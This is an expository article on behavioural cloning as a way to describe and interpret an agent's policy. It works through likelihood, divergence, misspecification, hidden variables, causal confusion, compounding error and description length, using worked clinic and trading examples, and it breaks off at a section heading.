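# Behavioural cloning as a description of an agent's policy, and how far the reconstructed policy can be understood

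## Policies, demonstrations and behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is a machine-learning method for reconstructing how an agent behaves from records of what it did. The agent can be anything that responds to situations, such as a person, an animal, a trained neural network or a language model. The method takes the recorded situations as inputs and the responses as outputs, and searches for a rule under which those responses are most probable.

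Engineers mostly use behavioural cloning to build machines that copy a skilled performer. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) credits the name to Bain and Sammut. It lists among the early successes a vehicle controller from Carnegie Mellon University, in which a small neural network learned to turn camera images into driving actions and later drove across North America. The term now also covers language models. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes their training as imitation of human text.

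The fitted rule can also serve as a description of the agent's behaviour. A hospital that wants to know how its clinicians decide whom to send for a scan might learn a good deal from a readable rule that reproduces their decisions, even if it has no need to automate them. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) borrows a distinction from economics between normative models, which specify the best behaviour, and descriptive models, which capture behaviour as it is. It gives a cloned policy as an example of a descriptive model.

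### States, actions and policies

At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. A policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in each state, and stochastic otherwise. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the agent took in them. Demonstrations can come from a person steering a robot by joystick, a hand-written control program, or a trained network that supplies actions on request (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

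Demonstrations record an agent's actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a crossroads. The driver may turn right with probability 80%, but the record shows only "turn right". Behavioural cloning therefore has to estimate the probabilities by pooling many visits to the same state, or to states that the fitted policy treats alike.

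Whoever compiled the record has usually chosen what counts as the state. If a clinician reacts to the drop since last year's memory score, a record with only this year's score omits information the decision depends on. This is called partial observability. The remedy is to let the policy depend on the past as well. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2023), which studies the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, defines a policy as a map from observed histories to action probabilities. But with two possible actions and two possible results per visit, there are 4 possible histories after one visit and 1,024 after five, so a table of the policy quickly becomes impractical to read.

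The last component is the policy class, Π, which is the set of candidate policies for the fit. It could contain every decision tree (nested yes-or-no tests that end in an action or in action probabilities) with at most four tests, or every neural network of a given shape. The analyst's choice of class limits the behaviour that the fitted policy can express and determines the form in which a reader sees that policy.

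### The objective

Suppose a demonstration runs through states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …. Its probability is a product of two sorts of factor. The environment contributes some of them (which state came first, which state followed each action) and the agent contributes the rest: π(a₁ | s₁), π(a₂ | s₂) and so on. The environment's factors stay the same whichever policy one tries, so they drop out of any comparison between policies. Multiplying thousands of probabilities gives numbers too small to handle comfortably, and the standard move is to add their logarithms instead. Since the logarithm rises whenever its argument does, the best policy stays the best. Behavioural cloning therefore returns

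π̂ = the policy in Π that maximises Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. The sum is the log-likelihood, and π̂ is the clone, or reconstructed policy. For actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, Santana uses the squared distance between the recorded action and the predicted one. That amounts to the same objective if the agent's actions scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width.

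In an invented record of 100 clinic visits, the state is a patient's score on a short questionnaire, normal or impaired, and the action is to order a further test or not. The policy class contains every policy with one probability of testing for each score. Sixty of the patients had normal scores, and clinicians ordered a further test for 6 of them. If p is the probability of testing after a normal score, these 60 visits contribute 6 log p + 54 log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. The slope of that expression, 6/p − 54/(1 − p), is zero at p = 6/60, so the value of p that maximises the likelihood is the observed frequency of testing. The same holds for impaired scores.

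| Score | Visits | Tests ordered | Fitted probability of a test | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | −19.5 |
| Impaired | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | −22.5 |
| All | 100 | 36 | | −42.0 |

If the class is restricted to policies with one probability for all visits, the best value is 0.36 and the log-likelihood falls to −65.3. These log-likelihoods are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by 0.693 converts them to 60.6 bits for the two-number policy and 94.3 bits for the one-number policy. The number of bits is the length, in yes-or-no digits, of the message an ideal code would need to report the 100 decisions to somebody who already has the scores and the policy. With a policy of tossing a fair coin, the message would take 100 bits. Knowing the overall rate of testing shortens it by fewer than 6 bits, and knowing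 how the rate varies with the score shortens it by another 34. The record is about 14 billion times more probable under the two-number policy than under the one-number policy.

A count of agreements cannot separate the clone from the rigid rule "test every impaired patient and no other". The rule and the clone's likelier action each agree with the clinician in 84 visits out of 100. But the rule gives probability zero to what the clinician did in the other 16 visits, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity.

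The clone in this example is about as readable as a policy can be, but its two numbers don't show what the clinician was attending to. The same numbers could result if the clinician went by how well patients followed the conversation, and the patients who followed it badly also scored badly. Telling these possibilities apart would require varying patients' scores without changing how well they followed the conversation, or the reverse.

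### Copying, matching and understanding

Hüyük and colleagues distinguish three aims that are easy to confuse: replicating an agent's actions, matching its performance, and understanding its behaviour. A clone replicates a clinician's actions if it orders tests for the same patients the clinician would have tested. Matching performance is a weaker requirement, since a policy could test different patients and still catch as many cases of disease. To understand the clinician's behaviour, a reader must be able to say which circumstances made a test more likely, and roughly by how much.

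Theorists of cloning often judge a learned policy by its performance. Sriraman and colleagues, for example, use regret, the expected total reward the policy loses relative to the agent it imitates. Two policies can have zero regret relative to each other and still differ in most of their actions, as long as the differences don't change the expected total reward. These differences don't matter to someone building a robot, but they make the copy a failure for someone who wants to know what the agent does. Even an accurate copy can be hard to understand, since a large network might predict the clinician's every order but give the reader only millions of numbers to examine.

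### The claim about simple and complex policies

Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023) suggest in *K-SHAP* that a clone of a simple policy can serve as its explanation. They wanted to sort anonymous orders on a stock exchange by the trading strategies behind them, and while setting up the problem they propose studying an agent by directly describing its mapping from states to actions. "For a simple policy the best explanation is often the model" itself, they write, because it is a parsimonious description of the behaviour. Models of complex policies, they say, are hard to study this way, so for those they turn to explainable AI, which develops tools for making sense of opaque models. They use these claims about simple and complex policies to motivate their method, but their experiments measure how well the method groups orders and do not test either claim separately.

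The wording is older. Lundberg and Lee (2017) begin the technical argument of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* with the sentence "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", then add that deep networks need a simpler stand-in because the original is hard to understand. The resemblance is too close to be an accident, but Coletta and colleagues do not cite the paper at the sentence in question. They cite it a few lines later for SHAP values, which it introduced. Each SHAP value is the share of one prediction credited to one input feature.

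Applying the sentence to policies instead of models changes its meaning more than the similar wording suggests. Lundberg and Lee's reason for their version is that a model represents itself perfectly. This is also true of a clone, but a clone is supposed to represent the agent it copies. The two-number policy represents the clinician imperfectly, and a reader cannot tell how imperfectly by examining the two numbers. The first half of the claim therefore requires both that a reader can understand the clone and that the clone has high fidelity to the agent, which means matching the agent's policy closely, including on inputs that somebody has changed.

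How far a reconstructed policy can be understood also depends on what "simple" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person can take in the whole model at once and, given an input, work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. By that standard, no family of models is inherently readable. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree's size can also be measured by either its number of leaves or its depth, and the two can differ greatly. A full binary tree twelve tests deep has 4,096 leaves, but tracing one decision takes only twelve steps, so a reader could follow any single case without grasping the policy. Lipton also requires that each input mean something to the reader, a test that a short tree over engineered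 or anonymous features would fail.

### Two routes to understanding

An analyst who wants an understandable policy may make it transparent by design, restricting the policy class in advance to forms that people can read. Or they may fit whatever predicts best and compute explanations of it afterwards. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers on agents that learn from rewards, Saulières (2025) counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy; half of the surrogates are decision trees.

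A surrogate tree is also a behavioural clone, although researchers classify it as a method of explanation. The opaque network is the agent, and its states and actions are the demonstrations. When an analyst first fits a network to a clinician's decisions and then fits a tree to the network, either step can introduce differences between the tree's decisions and the clinician's.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for transparency by design. Rudin argues that a separate explanatory model cannot have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Even when it agrees, it may use different features from the model. A model that predicts rearrest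 from age and criminal history can be imitated almost perfectly by one that uses race, because race is correlated with both. Anyone who read the imitator as an account of the model would draw the false and damaging conclusion that the model uses race. Rudin also doubts that making a model readable reduces its accuracy much where the features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

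This is a strong argument against explaining an opaque clone when a readable one would do as well, but it supports readable clones less than it may seem to. Rudin's remedy is to replace the black box with a transparent model. A hospital studying its clinicians cannot do that, because the clinicians are the subject. A transparent clone is like the explanation of Rudin's black box in that it is a second model that agrees with the original most of the time, possibly using different features. Making the clone transparent removes the error introduced by explaining it, but not the error in how it reproduces the clinician's decisions.

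Restricting the class may also leave out the behaviour we want to describe. Hüyük and colleagues grant that cloning is "arguably" transparent when the state contains everything relevant, since the result is then a plain mapping from states to actions. Under partial observability, the usual tool is a recurrent neural network, which carries a numerical summary of the past from step to step. They regard this summary, called the hidden state, as a black box. Economists who model behaviour in games face the same difficulty. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, remark that neural networks may fit such data arbitrarily well, but that the work then shifts from designing the model to interpreting it.

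Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a score for states and actions that the agent is assumed to maximise. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that behavioural cloning describes how an agent acts, while inverse reinforcement learning describes why. A reward function can be applied to new circumstances. If the clinic gets a cheaper test, one can work out what somebody with the same goals would do, whereas a clone only reproduces the old behaviour. However, demonstrations rarely identify a single reward. Even perfect records of an optimal agent are compatible with many, as Coletta and colleagues note, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Hüyük and colleagues also object that a reward is too far removed from individual actions. Someone who knows how a clinician weighs a missed diagnosis against the price of a test must still solve for the best policy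 to work out whether the next patient gets one.

### What could count as evidence

Few studies can examine the agent's true policy, the clone and a human reader's understanding together, so most provide evidence for only part of the claim. Mathematical results can establish when maximum likelihood estimates converge to the agent's policy as demonstrations accumulate, and when a policy is a shorter description than a reward, but they don't show whether a person can understand the policy. Experiments in which the researchers wrote or trained the agent themselves provide the clearest test of fidelity, because they can compare the clone with the original state by state, even in states that the demonstrations never reached. However, the agents in these experiments are artificial, and sometimes their policies have exactly the form that the method assumes.

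Records of real people are harder to use. A clone of a pilot can be tested in a simulator. If it crashes, its high likelihood on the pilot's recorded actions was little evidence of a good clone. If it lands, it has matched the pilot's performance, but it may not describe how the pilot makes decisions. Nobody can rerun a patient's illness under a cloned clinician, so researchers instead check whether the clone predicts decisions left out of the fit and ask other clinicians to judge it. A policy may pass both checks while getting the reasons for the decisions wrong.

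Choice experiments give the researcher more control, since the same situation can recur many times with one feature changed. Wang and colleagues fitted short programs to the rock-paper-scissors moves of 411 people and several language models, then scored the programs on held-out data, but they caution that a program found this way may not correspond to the causes of the behaviour.

The useful tests of the second half of the claim compare explanations of an opaque model with what the model does when its inputs change, or with inner workings that the researchers already know. Wang and colleagues estimate readability with Halstead effort, a formula from software engineering that counts the operators and operands in a program. This count can rank programs by how much there is to read, but only an experiment with people can show whether they can work out from a policy what it will do next.

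## What maximum likelihood recovers from demonstrations

With few demonstrations, a clone can be wrong because the sample happens to be unrepresentative. This matters less with more demonstrations, but some errors remain however many there are. Splitting the log-likelihood into two parts shows where these remaining errors come from.

### From likelihood to divergence

Write π* for the agent's policy and d*(s) for the share of its decisions that the agent makes in state s. As the record grows, the average negative log-likelihood per decision approaches

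L(π) = Σₛ d*(s) Σₐ π*(a | s) [−log π(a | s)].

Adding and subtracting log π*(a | s) inside the bracket splits the inner sum in two:

Σₐ π*(a | s) [−log π*(a | s)] + Σₐ π*(a | s) log [π*(a | s) / π(a | s)].

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the agent's choice in state s. It measures how unpredictable the choice is even to somebody who knows the agent's policy. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's policy to the candidate π. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, and it is zero only if the two policies give every action the same probability. So

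L(π) = average entropy of the agent + average divergence from agent to candidate,

where both averages weight each state by d*(s). The entropy doesn't contain π, so the policy with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest average divergence. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group does the same calculation in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which trained agents on recordings of people playing together in a virtual room.

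In the clinic example, suppose that the clinician's true probabilities of ordering a test are 0.10 after a normal score and 0.75 after an impaired one, the same as the frequencies in the record. The entropy then averages 0.42 nats per visit, which accounts for the two-number policy's entire loss of 42.0 nats over 100 visits. The policy with a single probability of 0.36 had a loss 23.3 nats higher. The extra loss is divergence, which is 0.18 nats for each visit with a normal score and 0.32 for each visit with an impaired one.

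An analyst who has only the record can measure the total loss, but not how much of it comes from the entropy of the clinician's decisions and how much from the clone's error. A loss of 0.42 nats per decision could come from a perfect clone of this clinician, or from a poor clone of a colleague whose decisions have zero entropy because they follow a strict rule.

The divergence is also asymmetric. It is infinite if a policy gives probability zero to something the agent does, as the rigid rule of testing only impaired patients does, but only about 0.05 nats per decision if a policy gives 5% to something the agent never does. If no candidate fits exactly, the best-fitting one will therefore tend to give some probability to actions the agent never takes, so small probabilities in a clone deserve some suspicion.

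### When the clone converges to the agent's policy

If the policy class contains π*, the minimum divergence is zero, and a policy attains it only if it matches π* in every state the agent visits. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states the result for policies that depend on the whole history. If the class contains the agent's policy and the optimiser finds the exact optimum, the clone and the agent have the same action probabilities after almost every history the agent produces.

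The speed of convergence depends on the size of the class. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a bound for a finite class that contains the agent's policy. With n independent demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's trajectories and the agent's. To compute it, one takes the square root of each trajectory's probability under the two policies, squares the difference and adds up over all trajectories. The result runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for policies with no trajectory in common. D itself is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the two.

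The formula gives stronger guarantees for readable classes because they are small. With twenty yes-or-no features and two actions, there are about 72 million decision trees with at most four tests. If one of them is the agent's policy, then with 95% confidence D is at most 0.21 after 1,000 demonstrations and at most 0.065 after 10,000. For a network of a million 16-bit weights, the formula guarantees nothing until there are more than 11 million demonstrations. Networks often learn from far fewer in practice, so this comparison applies only to the guarantees.

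In a state that the agent never visits, d*(s) is zero, and the clone's probabilities there don't affect the likelihood. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls the right response to unseen observations "nominally undefined". Without data, the architecture and training procedure determine a neural network's response, and a tree gives the response of whichever leaf covers the case. If nobody under 50 appears in the clinic's record, a tree that asks only about the score still gives a 30-year-old with an impaired score a 75% chance of a test. This looks the same as the 75% for patients in the record, unless the analyst prints beside each leaf the range of patients it was fitted to.

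States that demonstrators rarely visit pose a milder version of the same problem. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained a clone mainly on 95 hours of play by strangers in an online shooting game. The clone moved well around most of the map but badly in one region where human players rarely went.

### A policy class that is too small

The single probability of 36% in the clinic is wrong for both kinds of visit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem well-specified if some policy in the class reproduces the agent's distribution of trajectories, and misspecified otherwise. They note that the excess loss of any policy in the class over the best one equals its divergence from the agent minus the best policy's divergence. So a misspecified fit still converges, but to the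 policy in the class that diverges least from the agent.

The nearest member depends on the states the agent happened to visit. The 36% is an average of 10% and 75%, weighted by 60 and 40 visits. In a clinic where 90% of patients have normal scores, the fitted probability for the same clinician would be 16.5%. Somebody comparing the two clones might conclude that one clinician is half as willing to order tests as the other, when only the patients differ. A well-specified clone avoids this problem because a policy with zero divergence in every state is best under any weights.

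*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the error due to misspecification from errors due to a small sample or an imperfect search of the class. A better algorithm or more computation cannot reduce the misspecification error. This matters a good deal for readable clones, since few people's decisions will follow four yes-or-no tests exactly. Restricting the class to such small trees made learning quick, but it also makes the class likely to exclude the agent's policy.

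The policy with the lowest divergence from the demonstrator need not be the one a reader would choose. For example, suppose a dispatcher makes 200 decisions a day and the class contains only two policies. Policy A matches the dispatcher's probabilities exactly except on public holidays, one day in 100, when it gives a probability of only 1/10 to each thing the dispatcher does. Policy B is slightly wrong all the time, with a divergence of 0.02 nats per decision, roughly what results from giving 40% probability to an action the dispatcher takes half the time. A's divergence averages 0.01 × 200 × log 10 = 4.6 nats per day, and B's is 4.0. Maximum likelihood therefore selects B, although A matches the dispatcher exactly on 99 days in 100. B's small errors add up over a day, so an observer could tell its days from the dispatcher's more than four times in five.

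This can get worse as the sequence gets longer. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure both the clone and the best policy in the class by their squared Hellinger distance from the agent. They construct cases in which the best policy's distance is at most ε² while the clone's grows in proportion to ε²H, where H is the number of decisions in a demonstration. If the policies in the class can give probability zero to the agent's actions, there is no limit to how many times larger the clone's distance can be than the best policy's. This is a reason to put probabilities in the leaves of a tree instead of single actions.

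Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method that sums losses over individual decisions must sometimes have an error larger than the best policy's by a factor proportional to H. Their example has a misspecification of only 2 to the power −H, so the result may have little bearing on ordinary records. An estimator that compares whole trajectories gets within a constant factor of the best policy's error. It is impractical for large policy classes but takes little computation for a shortlist, so an analyst with a dozen candidate trees could use it to choose among them.

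*Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses a simpler measure of misspecification, the probability that a policy disagrees with the agent at least once in a trajectory. This is much stricter than the usual rate of agreement. If a tree agrees with the agent on 99% of decisions and its errors are independent, it will disagree with the agent at least once in 63% of sequences of 100 decisions.

### Information missing from the record

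Suppose that after a normal score, the clinician orders a test if and only if a relative reports trouble at home. Relatives report trouble in one in ten visits with a normal score, but the record omits their reports. The clone's probability of a test is again 10%, which makes the clinician's strict rule look like unpredictable variation.

In general, if the agent's choice depends on a recorded state s and something unrecorded, u, the clone converges to the average of π*(a | s, u) over the values of u that accompany s. The clone's probabilities therefore combine the agent's randomness with the analyst's ignorance of u, and the analyst cannot separate the two using the record. The average also depends on how often each value of u occurs where the data were recorded. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies how such policies behave when the process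 behind the data changes. In this clinic, if relatives started to report trouble in three visits out of ten, the clinician would order three times as many tests under the same policy, and the 10% would be wrong even as a forecast.

The missing information is often mundane. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention hand gestures at road junctions, which human drivers can read and a self-driving car may not. Counter-Strike players hear footsteps and gunfire, but Pearce and Zhu's clone received only images. For the final stage of training, Pearce and Zhu recorded a smaller set of expert demonstrations with the sound muted and the radar covered, so that the expert had no information the clone lacked. This works if one can arrange the demonstrations in advance, but it also changes the agent, because the clone then describes somebody playing without sound or radar.

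*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a clone fitted to the recorded variables achieves exactly the agent's performance, even when the record is missing information. Roughly, the recorded variables must block every route by which a hidden common cause could link the action to the outcome. For example, a clinician might order tests only on alternate days, with the same kinds of patients arriving every day. If the record omits the date, the clone tests half the patients at random. It will catch as many cases on average, but a reader could not work out the clinician's rule from it.

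### Several agents in one record

Suppose two traders place equal numbers of orders after price rises, but one always buys and the other always sells. If the record leaves out their names, maximum likelihood puts the probability of buying after a rise at one half, so the clone describes a trader who chooses at random. Its average loss is 0.69 nats per order, whereas a clone given the names would have zero loss. If one trader places three times as many orders as the other, the fitted probability of buying becomes 75% or 25%, depending on which trader is more active, even though each still responds to a rise in the same way.

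Formally, this is another case of missing information, in which the missing variable is the agent's identity. Pooling data from several agents is common, yet Osa and colleagues observe that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single demonstrator. In Pearce and Zhu's data, players with sniper rifles, about 20% of the data, moved less and aimed differently from players with other weapons. A clone trained on all the data played worse than one trained only on the 28% in which the player held the weapon the clone would use.

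How a clone handles this conflict depends on the training objective. Under maximum likelihood, it can give both actions their share of the probability. With squared error, it predicts their average, so if one trader buys and another sells the same number of shares, the clone orders zero shares. In early experiments, Pearce and Zhu found that when their clone had two possible paths, it aimed for a point midway between them. They solved this by dividing mouse movements into separate options and fitting a probability to each.

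Letting the policy depend on the past can conceal the problem. If each demonstration follows one trader, a single order is enough to identify the trader, and a clone with memory can predict perfectly from then on. Inspecting the clone would reveal the rule "after a rise, do what you did after the last one". That rule is true of both traders, but it makes a fixed difference between two people look like one person's habit. Coletta and colleagues designed their method for anonymous orders, which can't be linked to a trader's earlier orders in this way.

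A pooled clone is a misdescription only when a reader attributes it to an individual. Someone who wants to predict the next anonymous order can use the coin toss as it stands.

### A correlate in place of the cause

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this error with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It fits the demonstrations well, but the light is an effect of braking. When the network drives, nobody presses the brake, so the light never comes on.

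This problem barely lowers average accuracy. In 1,000 video frames with one stop lasting 50 frames, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the frame where the driver starts to brake and the frame where the driver releases the brake. Those are also the only frames where the driver changes action. An analyst can look for such errors by scoring the clone separately on the moments when the agent changes action.

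To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the agent's previous action to the state in several standard tasks, including the video game Pong and a simulated one-legged hopper. Networks with and without the previous action had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, and all reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Performance approached the expert's as demonstrations accumulated when the previous action was left out, but clones that received it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the clone with the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the clone without it but played worse.

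They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A clone that received the car's recent path scored better on held-out data than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The spreads around these averages are wide, but the clone that received the path did worse on every driving measure.

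The derivation shows why more of the same data will not help. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. States in which the cup and bowl are apart have weight zero, so a policy that follows the bowl has the same likelihood as one that follows the cup.

Deliberately breaking the correlation does help. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of the input variables. With n variables, this gives 2ⁿ possible accounts of what the expert responds to. The researchers choose between these accounts by asking the expert, if available, what to do in states where the accounts disagree. Otherwise, they let the candidate policies act and favour those that earn high rewards. Only the expert's answers are direct evidence about the expert. Selecting by reward finds a policy that works, but using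 it to explain the expert requires assuming that the expert's policy works for the same reasons. The expert's gaze is a less intrusive source of evidence, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses it to steer a clone away from irrelevant parts of an image.

The standard remedy for partial observability is to let the policy depend on the past, but causal confusion complicates this. A clone given a history can infer the agent's previous action and repeat it, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. An analyst who suspects missing information has to weigh the information a longer history adds against the new correlates it introduces.

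Readability helps expose reliance on a correlate, but only if the correlate looks absurd. Anybody who knows cars would reject a tree whose first split is whether the brake light is on, whereas the same dependence in a large network could go unnoticed. A tree that uses the questionnaire score looks sensible even if the clinician relies on how well patients follow the conversation.

### Compounding error and the length of the task

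When a clone acts for itself, one mistake can take it to a state that the agent never visited, where the demonstrations give no guidance and further mistakes are likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the robot acts.

Ross and Bagnell gave the standard analysis in 2010. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each of H steps, each step gives at most one unit of reward, and all remaining reward is lost after the first error. An error at step t loses up to H − t + 1 units, and summing over the steps gives an expected loss of up to about εH²/2. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is about 5 units. If each error lost only the reward for its own step, the limit would be 0.1 units. Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell's bound cannot be improved in general, since an environment with three states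 attains it.

Foster and colleagues show that a clone fitted by log-likelihood can do much better if the class contains the agent's policy. For a deterministic agent, the expected loss of reward is at most

8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps does not appear. For the class of 72 million trees and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 17% of R, whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The proof considers whole trajectories instead of single steps. Until the clone first disagrees with the agent, both follow the same path, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. The agent's own demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate it.

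The result has limits. R grows with H if rewards accumulate at every step, and |Π| grows with H if the policy has separate parameters for each step. For stochastic agents, the loss in general shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for simple, smooth policies with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

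The most serious limit for readable clones is that the class must contain the agent's policy. Foster and colleagues guaranteed this in their experiments by giving each clone the same network architecture as the expert. Their clones of a simulated walker and of a player of the Atari game Beamrider lost no more reward on longer tasks. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a strong dependence on length in similar tasks when the class was misspecified, and suggests that misspecification may be the more fundamental cause of compounding error. This dependence on length agrees with the factor of H that Rohatgi and colleagues derived.

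A clone's errors compound when an analyst uses it to simulate behaviour, for example to work out how many tests a patient will have had after five visits. This problem does not arise if the analyst only reads the clone state by state, because the clone never acts.

### Performance and descriptive accuracy

A bound on lost reward doesn't limit how differently the clone behaves, since policies that earn equal rewards can differ in most of their actions. Some imitation learning research exploits this deliberately. Foster and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the expert's first action is random in a complicated way. An algorithm that can query the expert about the states it reaches needs only a few episodes to match the expert's reward exactly. It never learns the first action well, because it can learn to correct for any mistake at the second step. *When Does On-Policy Interaction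 Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a general method that needs to represent only how much reward the expert can expect after each action, not the expert's policy. The method earned higher rewards than behavioural cloning, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues explain that such methods match the expert's return without matching how often the expert visits each state.

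When the state records everything that has happened so far, a clone that does nearly as well as the agent on every possible reward must behave nearly as the agent does. In the settings of this kind that Rohatgi and colleagues consider, with the total reward between 0 and 1, the clone's largest loss over all possible rewards equals the total variation distance between the agent's trajectories and the clone's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. But a robot, a pilot or a clinic has one reward or a few, and good results on those are much weaker evidence that the clone behaves like the agent.

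For description, the more useful theorem in Foster and colleagues' work is the bound on the Hellinger distance, from which they derive the bound on reward. But even if the distance is zero, the clone is guaranteed to match the agent only in situations that arise when nobody interferes. If the cup always stands beside the bowl, a clone that follows the bowl can reproduce the agent's trajectories exactly, and its mistake appears only when somebody moves the bowl.

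## When a policy is the shortest description of behaviour

Coletta and colleagues base their argument for simple clones on parsimony. Likelihood alone can't measure parsimony, because adding parameters to a policy never lowers the best likelihood it can reach. A policy with a separate probability for each of the 100 clinic visits could reproduce every decision perfectly, but only by restating the record. Description length avoids this problem by adding the bits needed to describe the policy to the bits needed to encode the actions given that policy.

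### A message in two parts

Suppose someone has the 100 patients' scores and wants to know what the clinician decided. A sender first states a policy, then uses its probabilities to encode the decisions. As before, the decisions take 94.3 bits under the one-number policy and 60.6 bits under the two-number policy.

The number of bits needed to state the policy depends on how precisely the sender gives the probabilities. A frequency estimated from n visits is uncertain by roughly 1/√n, so finer detail is mostly noise. About √n steps of that size fit between 0 and 1, and picking one takes ½ log₂ n bits. With 100 visits there are ten steps, so each probability takes 3.3 bits. Rounding the probability of 0.75 to 0.8 adds 0.4 bits to the encoded decisions. Stating it to three decimal places would save those 0.4 bits but take about 10 bits instead of 3.3.

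The one-number policy therefore takes 97.6 bits in all, barely less than the 100 bits needed to encode every decision as a coin toss, and the two-number policy takes 67.2. A policy with twenty numbers takes 66.4 bits before it encodes any actions. To have a lower total than the two-number policy, it would have to encode all 100 decisions in less than 0.8 bits, which means giving the clinician's actual choices a typical probability of more than 99.4%.

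A larger policy is more likely to give the shortest description when the record is long. With 10,000 visits and the same frequencies, the eighteen extra numbers would take 120 bits to state. The decisions would take about 6,060 bits under the two-number policy, so the larger policy would only have to shorten that part by about 2% to offset its extra numbers.

For the same reason, the shortest description of a small record can leave out a real pattern. Suppose the clinician is twice as likely to test older patients after a normal score, and the record shows tests for 2 of 30 younger patients and 4 of 30 older ones. Giving the two age groups separate probabilities saves 0.5 bits in describing the decisions but takes 3.3 bits to state. At these frequencies, including age would not shorten the description until the record had about 900 visits.

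### The rival claim for rewards

Brevity is also an argument for describing agents by their rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to recover the reward function behind observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat this almost word for word, but call it a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests.

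The claim is about tasks, which differ from an agent's behaviour. Two drivers can both want to arrive quickly and safely but drive very differently. Coletta and colleagues call the policy a parsimonious description of behaviour and the reward the most succinct representation of the agent's goals.

To get actions from a reward, a reader needs a planner (a procedure that turns rewards into choices) and a model of what each action leads to. A fair comparison with a clone would count the length of the reward, the planner, the model and a description of every action that departs from the plan. If the reader already has the planner and the model, or can reuse them for many agents, the reward may well be the shorter description.

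Abbeel and Ng point out that blindly following an expert's path along a highway would fail because the traffic is different each time. This is a good argument against copying a trajectory, but a weaker one against copying a policy, which can also respond to the traffic.

### Many rewards for one policy

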